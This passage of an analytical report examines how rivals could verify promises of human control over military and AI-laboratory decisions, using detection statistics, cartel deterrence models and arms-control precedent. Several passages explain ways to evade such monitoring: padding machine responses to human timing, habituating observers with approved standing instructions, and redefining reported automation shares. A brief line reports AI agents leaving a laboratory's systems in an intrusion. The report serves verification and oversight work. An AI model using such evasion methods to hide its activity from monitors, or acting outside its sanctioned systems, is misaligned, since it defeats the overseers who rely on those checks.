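Almost three-quarters of the alarms are false, even though the test gives the right answer for 95 percent of desks. People who overlook how rare breaches are expect most alarms to be true, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. An alarm still raises the chance of a breach from 2 to 27 percent, while the absence of one lowers it to 0.2 percent.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more violators. A test that always caught both violators would raise the 27 percent only to 29, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to 65. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached the same conclusion about computer security. Its example is a small installation that logs a million events a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20, flagging just one in 100,000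 innocent events would make about a third of its alarms false.

Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most operators would lose all faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. He also repeats an old piece of security wisdom, that an intruder should try to get around an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because guards who are used to false alarms will probably be lax if the intruder sets it off. A rival could exploit the same habit by issuing many properly approved standing instructions before it automates anything, so that the observer gets used to fast responses with innocent explanations.

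Repeated testing makes false alarms accumulate. If the observer tests a compliant desk every week, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the desk has a 93 percent chance of at least one within a year. An observer who responded to every alarm with punishment would therefore punish nearly every compliant desk within a year, but *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the signals makes a detector useless.

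Waiting for a second alarm is one compromise. If false alarms are independent, two alarms in a row raise the probability that a breach has occurred to 87 percent. But if one standing instruction caused both alarms, the second adds almost no evidence.

### Adding up the evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to wait. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide, with error risks that the investigator chooses in advance. His sequential probability ratio test takes the likelihood ratio of each new observation and adds its logarithm to a running total. The observer raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper line, clears the rival if it reaches a lower line, and otherwise keeps watching. If $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate and $\beta$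 the permitted rate of misses, the lines are approximately

$$\text{alarm at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{clear at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose a desk responds within a second to 1 percent of events when people decide and to 40 percent when machines do. The observer accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and a miss rate of 5 percent, which puts the alarm line at ln 950, or 6.86, and the clearing line at −2.99. A fast response is 40 times as likely from a machine as from a person, so it adds ln 40, or 3.69, to the running total. A slow response has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.99, so it subtracts 0.50.

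A desk whose first three responses are fast, slow and fast reaches 3.69 − 0.50 + 3.69 = 6.88, which is enough for an alarm. A desk whose first six responses are all slow reaches −3.00 and is cleared.

If machines make every decision, the total rises by an average of 0.4 × 3.69 − 0.6 × 0.50, or 1.18, per decision. The test ends at the alarm line 95 percent of the time and at the clearing line 5 percent of the time, for an average final total of 6.36. Dividing 6.36 by 1.18 gives an estimate of 5.4 decisions to detection. The exact average is closer to 6.5, because the last fast response usually carries the total well past the alarm line.

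Partial automation takes far longer to detect. If machines make a tenth of the decisions, the share of fast responses is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 percent. The table applies the same calculation to three levels of automation.

| Automated share | Fast responses | Average decisions to reach a verdict on a violator | Average decisions to reach a verdict on a compliant desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 5 or 6 | 6 or 7 |
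| 10% | 4.9% | about 160 | about 125 |
| 1% | 1.39% | about 9,300 | about 4,900 |

A different analysis of the same responses would not shorten the wait by much, because Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. If the rival delays its automated responses to match the timing of human ones, every likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the total never changes, however many decisions are observed.

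Each row of the table is a separate test, so the observer has to decide in advance how small a violation to look for. The test for full automation clears any desk whose first six responses are slow. A desk that automates a tenth of its decisions will start that way 74 percent of the time, so this test would usually miss the violation.

The time needed to detect a violation also depends on whether the promise is a total ban or a numerical limit. *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, judged total bans easier to verify, and the calculations here support that. It takes about 160 decisions to detect a desk that automates 10 percent when the promise allows none, but about 1,400 to detect one that automates 60 percent under a cap of 50 percent.

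### When the assumptions fail

Wald's calculation assumes that decisions are independent. Suppose a compliant desk's fast responses always come in pairs, because one standing instruction sends two orders. Fast responses still make up 1 percent of the total, but two close together can trigger an alarm. In the test for full automation, the chance of a false alarm within the first three decisions is then about 1 percent, ten times the permitted rate. In the test for 10 percent automation, a single instruction that sends five orders at the start would trigger an alarm.

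An observer who can tell which decisions belong together can count each group as one observation. This prevents the false alarms but slows the test. If decisions come in groups of ten, and all the decisions in a group share the same speed, detecting 10 percent automation takes about 160 groups, or 1,600 decisions.

Observing more decisions does not correct a wrong estimate of how often humans respond quickly, and when a test is meant to detect small violations, even a small error in that estimate can cause false alarms. If the test is set up for staff who respond quickly 1 percent of the time, but the staff at a compliant desk do so 1.39 percent of the time, that desk will look exactly like one that automates 1 percent of its decisions. A test for that violation will then flag the compliant desk 95 percent of the time.

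A verdict can also become outdated, since a desk that passes the test can automate the next morning. The observer can start a new test after each clearance, but a desk that makes 1,000 decisions a day would complete about eight of the 10 percent tests daily. At the permitted error rate, a compliant desk would trigger a false alarm about every four months.

Another method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a single running total and never lets it fall below zero, so a long record of human decisions cannot hide a later switch to automation. But even a compliant rival will eventually trigger an alarm, so the observer must choose an acceptable average time between false alarms.

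### Can noisy monitoring sustain cooperation?

An agreement can survive unreliable monitoring if the added risk of setting off an alarm outweighs the gain from cheating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for cartels, whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that someone cheated or that demand fell. In their model, the firms stop restricting output for a while whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger. This threat deters cheating, but weak demand still causes occasional price wars.

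A simple version for promises of human control uses five quantities:

- $c$ is what the rival gains from each period of cooperation.
- $g$ is the extra gain from cheating for one period.
- $d$ is the chance of an alarm in a period when the rival cheats.
- $a$ is the chance of an alarm in a period when it complies.
- $\delta$ is the value today of one unit of benefit next period.

Suppose any alarm ends the agreement permanently, after which the rival gains nothing more from it. Let $V$ be the total value to a compliant rival of being in the agreement. It receives $c$ now and keeps the agreement for another period with probability $1-a$, so

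$$V = c + \delta(1-a)V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{c}{1-\delta(1-a)}$$

A rival that cheats for one period gains $g$ but raises the chance of losing the agreement from $a$ to $d$. It will comply if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

$$g \le \delta(d-a)V$$

With $c = 1$, $g = 2$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $a = 0.05$, $V$ is 1/0.145, or 6.9. If $d$ is 0.5, the rival's expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.9, or 2.8, which exceeds $g$, so it complies. If $d$ is 0.3, the expected loss is only 1.6, so it cheats. The rival complies once $d$ reaches about 0.37. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it misses most violations in any one period.

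False alarms weaken deterrence by shortening the agreement's expected life, which lowers $V$, and by narrowing the gap between how often cheaters and compliant parties trigger an alarm. If $a$ doubles to 0.1 while $d$ stays at 0.5, the expected loss from cheating falls to 1.9 and cooperation fails. A less sensitive test can work better if it raises fewer false alarms. With $d$ at 0.4 and $a$ at 0.02, the expected loss is 2.9 and the agreement is worth 8.5 to the rival instead of 6.9.

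The formula includes only false alarms about one rival. If two rivals watch each other, each with $d = 0.5$ and $a = 0.05$, and either alarm ends the agreement, $V$ falls to 5.3 and the expected loss from cheating falls to 2.05, only slightly more than the gain of 2.

The threat is also hard to carry out. If it works, nobody cheats, so both sides know that every alarm is false and would rather keep cooperating. But a rival that expects forgiveness has no reason to comply. The threat is less wasteful if the breakdown is temporary. With $d = 0.5$, suspending cooperation for ten periods is just enough to deter cheating, and raises the agreement's value from 6.9 to 7.7.

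The theory of cartels suggests that an observer should reserve punishment for the evidence that best distinguishes violators, rather than punish weak evidence lightly and strong evidence heavily. The observer should use weaker evidence to decide where to look next. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that some of the best symmetric arrangements in Green and Porter's model use only two levels of output. In a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes less severely is generally less efficient, because the wider range separates good behavior from bad less well.

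### Responses to an alarm

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival is in breach, $B$ the benefit of acting against a real violator and $C$ the harm of acting against a compliant one. Acting is worthwhile if $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If wrongful retaliation does nine times as much harm as justified retaliation does good, the observer should be at least 90 percent sure of a breach before retaliating. If a mistaken private question does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good, the observer needs to be only about 9 percent sure before asking. The single alarm at the start of this section meant a 27 percent chance of a breach, which is enough to justify asking a question but not retaliating.

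| Response | What it can add | Harm if the rival is compliant | How a violator can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer observation | More decisions, or a different kind of evidence | Little | Stop automating for a while |
| Private query | An innocent explanation | Some embarrassment | Lie |
| Request for records | Who approved what, and when | Loss of some secrets | Alter the records or rely on nominal approval |
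| Inspection | A check of records against staff and software | Exposure of sensitive systems and disruption | Change the software before or after the visit |
| Retaliation | No evidence; it imposes a cost | Loss of cooperation, and perhaps escalation | Prepare for it in advance |

Closer observation is the easiest response because it needs no cooperation. Arms-control treaties have protected it by forbidding interference with the other side's satellites and radars. Under New START, for example, Russia could not drape nets over its mobile missiles to hide them (Gottemoeller 2020, *The New START Verification Regime*). An agreement on automation could likewise forbid delays added only to disguise machines. The ban would be hard to enforce, though, because a delay that gives people time to think looks the same from outside.

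A private query is useful if a compliant rival can answer it better than a violator can. Suppose 80 percent of compliant desks can explain an alarm, for example with a dated instruction that predicts the exact response, but only 10 percent of violators can produce a convincing story. After one alarm, a satisfactory answer would lower the chance of a breach from 27 to 4 percent, and an unsatisfactory one would raise it to 62 percent. A 62 percent chance would justify requesting records, but it is below the 90 percent needed for retaliation.

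Asking first can also strengthen deterrence. If only unexplained alarms end the agreement, $a$ falls from 0.05 to 0.01 while $d$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. The agreement's value rises from 6.9 to 9.2, and the expected loss from cheating rises from 2.8 to 3.6. But if the observer accepts any plausible excuse, violators can explain alarms as easily as compliant rivals can. Then $d$ drops to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 0.7 and cheating becomes worthwhile, so the observer would be better off not asking.

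A precise question can reveal the observer's method. If a desk learns that its 40-millisecond response on Tuesday raised suspicion, it knows to slow down similar responses. SIPRI notes that uncertainty about the observer's abilities adds to deterrence, but that too much secrecy leaves the public unable to judge whether verification works.

Rivals need a channel for such questions before they have a dispute. SIPRI recommends a standing commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations, and would allow formal charges only after that process is finished. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which came out of a 2023 workshop on AI and international security, lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among related measures that governments or AI laboratories could adopt without a formal treaty.

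Some evidence suggests that many apparent violations are misunderstandings. According to The Moscow Times' *Close the Verification Gap*, Gottemoeller told a Senate committee in 2010 that the two sides had resolved most compliance issues under START, a US-Soviet nuclear treaty, and that most of these issues reflected differing interpretations of its complex inspection rules. She had negotiated the successor treaty, New START, and was defending it, so she had reason to play down the disputes. Automation agreements would invite similar disagreements, since the two sides might understand "human approval" differently.

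Even undisputed facts may not settle whether a rival has broken an agreement. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990, the United States discovered that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some of these missiles (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). None of the three was a party to the treaty, so the discovery did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken it. A rival that had promised to make certain decisions itself might similarly let a contractor automate them.

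A request for records or an inspection should match the seriousness of the suspected breach. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) separates technical violations, such as late reports and commanders' mistakes, from material breaches that affect a treaty's basic purpose. Under an agreement to keep people in decisions, a clerk forgetting to log an approval would be a technical violation, but managers removing people from decisions would be a material breach.

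Inspections work better if both sides can treat them as routine. Ifft notes that states have rarely used challenge inspections, which one side demands in response to a suspicion. He argues that they should become an accepted way to resolve ambiguities rather than an accusation to avoid at all costs. One way to do this would be to let each side demand a few inspections a year without giving a reason, so that a demand would reveal little about its suspicions.

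Nuclear inspectors already use weak outside evidence to choose where to look. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how national intelligence agencies pass tips to international inspectors, who investigate suspect sites. He finds no known major failures in the strongest version of this system, while an earlier version that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. This record supports combining outside evidence with access to sites. It is less informative about outside evidence alone, and it omits any violations that were never discovered.

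### Detecting a violation in time

No monitoring system catches everything, so the parties need a standard for what is good enough. The classic standard, which Gottemoeller attributes to the US arms negotiator Paul Nitze, is that verification is effective if it detects cheating in time to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. SIPRI reached a similar standard after reviewing almost 40 years of arms control, and warned that treating every possible violation as equally important creates political tensions that no verification system can survive.

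For automation, this standard converts the number of decisions a test needs into time. If a desk makes 1,000 decisions a day, an observer can detect 10 percent automation within a day and 1 percent within about ten days. If a committee makes one decision a day, detecting 10 percent takes more than five months and detecting 1 percent takes about 25 years. That wait may not matter if automating 1 percent of the committee's decisions gives the rival no important advantage, but it matters a great deal if the 1 percent includes the decision to start a war.

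Critics object that "significant" can become an excuse for inaction. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, complains that Russia violated several provisions of New START for years, and its central limits at least some of the time, without the State Department ever announcing a significant violation. As an example of the opposite problem, SIPRI recounts that three US administrations reported excellent compliance with the SALT nuclear agreements and that the Reagan administration rejected that judgment on the same evidence. Agreeing in advance on what counts as significant, and on which response each level of evidence allows, would leave less room for both problems.

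Timely detection is useless unless the observer can also respond. Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes the worst case as a treaty that is hard to verify and leaves a country with little ability to deny a cheater the benefits of cheating. If people also overestimate how well verification works, they may neglect other ways of protecting themselves.

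A sudden switch to automation is the hardest case for Nitze's standard. A rival might leave decisions to people for years, then hand all of them to software in a crisis. The observer would need to see five or six decisions to detect the change, and software that responds in 50 milliseconds could make them in a third of a second.

An observer who cannot detect the switch in time can only make it less rewarding. According to Dodge, when the Senate considered New START, the State Department argued that a Russian leader tempted to break out of the treaty would have to consider how many extra warheads the United States could load onto its bombers and missiles. A party to an automation agreement could similarly keep its own automated system ready but switched off. But that system would also let the party break the agreement in an instant, which gives its rival the same reason for concern.

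## Checking promises of human control in armed forces and AI laboratories

The United States and China have begun to promise that people will stay in charge of military decisions. The promises contain no numbers or definitions, and neither government has said how it would check whether the other was keeping them. An observer would therefore have to decide what counts as a breach before looking for one.

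### The US-China understandings

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the same interview, Bessent described the understanding more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

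An observer would monitor the narrow and broad promises very differently. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign, and software then selects and strikes 4,000 targets over a week. The army has kept the narrow promise because a person approved the campaign. To keep the broad one, a person would have had to take part in all 4,000 decisions, and an observer could compare that number with the size of the army's staff. The narrow promise requires only one human order, so an observer could not detect a breach of it from the number or speed of the strikes.

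The official Chinese account is more general and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Nine days after the meeting, neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

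In an earlier and more specific commitment, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In September 2026, the two governments added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the September arrangements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. But according to the same article, once rivals share expectations about each other's behavior, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

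Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the American and Chinese governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy. His proposal came out of a long-running dialogue between security experts from the two countries. Neither government has publicly endorsed the dialogue's proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

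### The Geneva mandate

A wider effort is under way in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference that ended on November 21, 2026, its members gave government experts two years to write an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The members did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

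The experts must reach consensus and report in 2028, with a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Their previous mandate was only to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

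The United States had argued for a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against, and China abstained. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

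The conference also endorsed elements that the experts had agreed on in September, and these matter more to an observer than the mandate does. They exclude attacks in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. A missile that a person aims at a particular bridge, to strike at noon, would fall outside the definition, while a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley could fall within it. This partly settles how specific an advance authorization must be, though an observer still cannot tell the two cases apart by speed.

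Under the elements, states should also limit the scale, duration, area and target types of an operation, be able to switch weapons off where feasible, and guard against automation bias. An outside observer could see how long and how widely a weapon operated, but would have to learn from the state what limits it had set. An off switch, like a veto, would leave almost no visible evidence.

### Speed on the battlefield

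Public information does not always show how involved people were in an individual attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defense industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology.

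Kallenborn cites this case in arguing that observers should study weapons in use instead of trying to control their production. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have made autonomous paintball turrets at home. Kallenborn suggests that observers with suitable sensors might be able to see the speed of such weapons in combat.

To measure a reaction time, the observer has to know what the weapon reacted to and when. Suppose a truck drives out from under some trees, and a drone overhead turns to attack it 0.6 seconds later. If the drone's operator uses a satellite link that takes half a second in each direction, receiving the picture and sending a command takes at least a full second, so the operator could not have ordered the attack after seeing the truck emerge. Knowing the link delay helps the observer because the delay raises the minimum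 time for a remote human response.

If the operator is two kilometers away and uses a direct radio link, that delay almost disappears, and an alert person might just manage to respond in 0.6 seconds. The operator may also have seen the truck earlier through another drone's camera and told the first drone to attack when the truck came into the open. The truck's army knows when the truck moved, but not when the enemy first saw it.

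An army that jams a drone's control link would know more precisely when the stimulus occurred, because it chooses the moment. If the drone picks out a new target after losing contact, nobody is directing it live, though the army would have to be sure it had cut every link. The evidence is much weaker if the drone only completes an attack already under way because, as Kallenborn notes, a drone may use machine vision to guide itself over the last part of its flight even though a person selected the target.

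Altmann observes that reaction time matters little in a strongly asymmetric conflict, while against an equal opponent a delay can mean losing the target or the weapon. An army fighting a much weaker enemy could hide the speed of its drones by making them wait a minute before each attack, and it would lose little by doing so. Tests of speed would therefore be most useful in wars between equals.

Some very fast reactions would also be legal. Altmann would exempt close-in defenses such as the US Phalanx, which can fire automatically at incoming threats. An observer who cannot tell which weapon fired might mistake a permitted defense for a violation.

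### How many operators a swarm needs

Kallenborn's other indicator is the number of drones. Suppose 300 drones attack, and captured documents show that the unit responsible has 12 operators. If each person can direct five drones, the unit can direct only 60, leaving 240 without live human direction. But if the drones fly in formations of 25 and one person can steer a whole formation, 12 people can direct all 300.

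Counting groups that maneuver separately, as Altmann suggests, avoids this problem. Say the 300 drones split into 60 groups. Forty-two groups hit depots and bridges, which drones could do by following preprogrammed routes, without an operator or any autonomous choice of target. The other 18 hit vehicles that had moved since the launch. Only these 18 groups are good evidence that someone or something was choosing targets during the attack.

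| Groups one operator can direct | Operators needed for all 60 groups | Operators needed for the 18 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 |

The unit has enough operators for the 18 groups if each can direct two. An observer who overlooked preprogrammed routes and counted all 60 groups could raise a false alarm, because the unit would seem to have too few operators unless each could direct five.

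Timing can make the test stricter. If all 18 groups chose their targets within the same 20 seconds, and a person needs 20 seconds to examine a target and approve an attack, 12 operators could have approved at most 12 attacks, however many groups each can steer. At least six attacks then went ahead without a proper review in that period.

The number of operators is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, so an army at war may well have dozens of spare operators within radio range. It could also station extra operators near a swarm to make human control look plausible. A swarm with too many groups therefore justifies asking for records but doesn't prove a violation.

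### Recovered drones

Armies that use drones in large numbers also lose many of them, and investigators can examine the wreckage. Kallenborn lists flight logs, images, video and components as possible evidence. If a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, he considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. The presence of a chip designed for AI does not prove that a drone was autonomous, but he regards the lack of one as strong evidence that it had no autonomous capability.

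Both inferences have exceptions. A drone with no receiver may have followed a route to coordinates that a person chose. If hobbyists can build an autonomous turret, a drone with an ordinary processor might be able to attack anything that moves, so the lack of an AI chip is better evidence against sophisticated target selection than against autonomy in general.

Investigators can compare commercial drones with known software and parts, but have no such reference for most military ones. Sophisticated military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so the drones most likely to be autonomous may be underrepresented in the wreckage that investigators find. Even an intact drone shows mainly what it could do. If it could work with or without an operator, investigators would need a log of the particular attack to learn whether an operator was involved.

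### Sealed engagement records

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme that would supply that log. For every attack by a remotely operated weapon, the army would keep a record of what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and the identities of the operator and commander. A device would compute from the record a short code that would change if even one bit of the record were changed.

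An international organization would collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the attacks except their timing. Months later, when the details would no longer help an enemy, the organization could request the record of a particular attack and check it against its code. In Altmann's version, a suspiciously fast reaction or too many independent sub-swarms could prompt a request. The organization could also choose attacks at random.

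Even weak outside evidence can make such requests much more effective. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, and machines decide 20 of them. If the organization requests 50 records at random, it has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one of the 20. Now suppose observers flag suspiciously fast attacks, and this catches 80 percent of the violations (about 16) but also flags 5 percent of the compliant attacks (about 49). If the organization requests 50 of those 65 records, about 12 will be from violations, and it is almost certain to get at least one.

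If the army slows its automated attacks to human speed, the flags will be no better than a random choice. They could be worse, because an army that knows how observers choose records could make sure its violations never look suspicious. The organization should therefore always request some records at random.

Outside observers could also notice attacks that the army never recorded. If they count ten drone strikes in an hour and the organization holds only seven codes for that hour, the army has three strikes to explain. The records would show how long the operator looked at a target before giving the command, which no outside observer can see. If an operator approved 200 attacks after two seconds each, investigators would have good evidence that the approval was nominal.

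Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Altmann expects the extra equipment for the scheme to cost little, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, but he calls for more testing and a systematic study of ways to cheat. Because the records arrive months after the attack, they can deter a violation but can't reveal one during a crisis.

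The scheme also enforces a stricter rule than the one Bessent described. Gubrud and Altmann want proof that a person directly controlled each attack, and say supervision is not enough. An army whose officers only supervised its drones would fail their test but could still claim that people were "involved".

### Nuclear command

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors can measure, but no instrument can measure whether a person or a machine would decide to launch. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

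Behavior also reveals little, because an automated system and a human-controlled one produce the same record as long as nobody launches a nuclear weapon. Both sides hope nobody ever will. On the day Trump and Xi met, they and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

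Suppose an automated system has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake each year, and a human-controlled one has none. The automated system would still have a 74 percent chance of going 30 years without a mistaken launch. After 30 such years, an observer who initially thought the two systems equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance of automation only from 50 to 43 percent. If people can also launch by mistake, the absence of a launch is even weaker evidence of human control.

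Exercises at least give outsiders something to observe. An outsider who can detect radio traffic or missile movements might learn how quickly orders follow a simulated warning and whether they pass through staffed command posts. An exercise that simulates the loss of the state's leaders could reveal more. If launch orders still went out within seconds, they would probably have come from a machine or from instructions approved beforehand.

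Exercises would be too rare for a statistical test. If a rival held three a year, each with one launch decision, an observer using the sequential test described earlier would need about two years to detect full automation and more than 50 to detect a system that decides one case in ten. These figures also assume that the observer can time each response, but the exercising state sends the simulated warning over its own networks, so the observer may not know when it begins. The two states could agree to announce the start of each warning, but a state that knows it is being timed can have people make the decisions that day.

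Automation can also reduce human judgment while leaving the final decision to a person. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, uses AI to organize and analyze incoming information for commanders. It also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. A president who authorizes a launch based on a machine's assessment has kept the 2024 promise, even if the machine has already excluded every other interpretation of the data.

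Relying on a machine's assessment is also dangerous outside launch decisions. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report in the spring of 2026 that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. An observer is more likely to learn about this kind of automation from published strategies and budgets than from watching missiles. Those documents show what a state plans to buy, but not how much its officers rely on it.

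An observer who notices something strange may have little time to ask about it. Experts in the US-China dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such incidents. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing one because Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the 2023 balloon incident. She expects that in a crisis China's leaders might need days to agree on a response. A private query is usually one of the easiest responses to an alarm, but in a crisis the answer could come too late.

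### What outsiders can see of an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory could promise that people will direct its research, or that machines will do no more than a fixed share of it. Outsiders cannot see the relevant decisions, such as which experiments to run, how to interpret the results and what to build next, so they have to rely on byproducts of the work to check either promise.

Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 such traces by how feasible each is to collect and how much it reveals. Their ratings concern runaway AI systems, so they don't apply directly to a laboratory that uses AI openly in its own research.

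The most promising trace in their study, rated high in value and medium in feasibility, is network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers. An advanced agent has to send each step of its reasoning through a model, and a few cloud providers run most of the best ones. This traffic could reveal a lot about a small laboratory that rents its models. The trace is weakest for leading laboratories, which rivals would most want to monitor, because they can run agents on their own models and computers, and those agents' requests may never cross a network that outsiders can observe.

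Public code is easier to collect, and Bollinger and colleagues rate its value as medium. An observer could apply the methods for estimating the machine-written share of code to a laboratory's public repositories, or look for a structural break in the number of changes. But the repositories contain only what the laboratory chooses to release, which probably excludes the code for its most important experiments. Commit dates can also mislead, because they normally come from the computer of the person or program that made the commit and are easy to alter.

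Bollinger and colleagues also rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to collect and of medium value. These might show how many computers a laboratory buys, but the same computers can train models, serve customers and run research agents. If agents account for 2 percent of a laboratory's computing and their use doubles, the total rises by only 2 percent. An observer could easily mistake that increase for a change in customer demand. Heavy use at night isn't evidence of automated research either, since a training run continues overnight whether a person or an agent designed it.

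The pace of releases is public, but each laboratory releases very few models. If a laboratory releases four models one year and eight the next, the increase of four is only slightly larger than the difference of about three and a half that chance alone would typically produce. A laboratory can also hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons, or release several small models instead of one large one.

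Staffing figures help only when compared with output. If a laboratory's research staff grows by 10 percent while its published results double, each researcher seems to be producing about 80 percent more. Automation could explain that, but so could more computing power, outside contractors or a decision to publish previously secret work. The workload formula would give a firmer answer, but it requires the number of decisions, and outsiders cannot count unpublished experiments.

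A laboratory's agents sometimes leave its systems and become visible to outsiders, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion showed what agents could do without close supervision, but it revealed very little about what share of OpenAI's research they did.

### What laboratories report about themselves

Laboratories know far more about their own automation than outsiders do, but the usefulness of any figure they publish depends on how it is defined. Google's 2024 figure for AI-generated code, for example, did not measure who decided what to build.

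Suppose a laboratory runs 200 experiments in a week. AI agents write the code for 180, run 150 without help and propose 40. People alone decide which results to use in the next model. The laboratory could truthfully report that it has automated 90, 75, 20 or 0 percent of its research. If it had promised to stay below 50 percent, it would have broken that promise by the first two measures but not by the other two.

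Another laboratory might count hours of work instead of experiments. If its agents handle many short tasks and its researchers handle a few long ones, the automated share will be high by number of tasks and low by hours. Two laboratories that work the same way could publish very different figures, and a laboratory could lower its figure by changing what it counts.

Outside evidence cannot easily correct these reports because it measures different things. An estimate based on public code is closest in meaning to the 90 percent figure in the example, while a promise that people will direct the research is closest to the 20 or 0 percent figure. If an observer estimates that machines wrote 85 percent of a laboratory's public code and the laboratory reports that people direct 80 percent of its research, they can both be right.

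The laboratory's motives also affect how credible its figure is. A high figure may impress investors and customers, while a low one may reassure regulators. A figure that goes against the laboratory's interests is more credible than one that serves them, but an observer may not know which interest was stronger when the laboratory published it.

An agreement between laboratories would need a common unit, such as the experiment, and a common list of the decisions that count. The laboratories could then keep sealed logs of who made each decision and disclose a random sample, much as armies would under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. Armies could reveal their records after a battle, but a laboratory's experiments may stay commercially sensitive for years. The laboratories might therefore accept only an inspector who could read the sample without sharing it with their competitors.

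### Comparing the domains

Methods from financial markets rely on frequent, precisely timed events and independent labels. These are rarely available for armies and laboratories, so the methods transfer poorly. A laboratory that keeps its research private can hide its automation without slowing anything down.

| Domain | Events an observer can see | Known stimulus times | Ground truth | Ease of concealment |
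|---|---|---|---|---|
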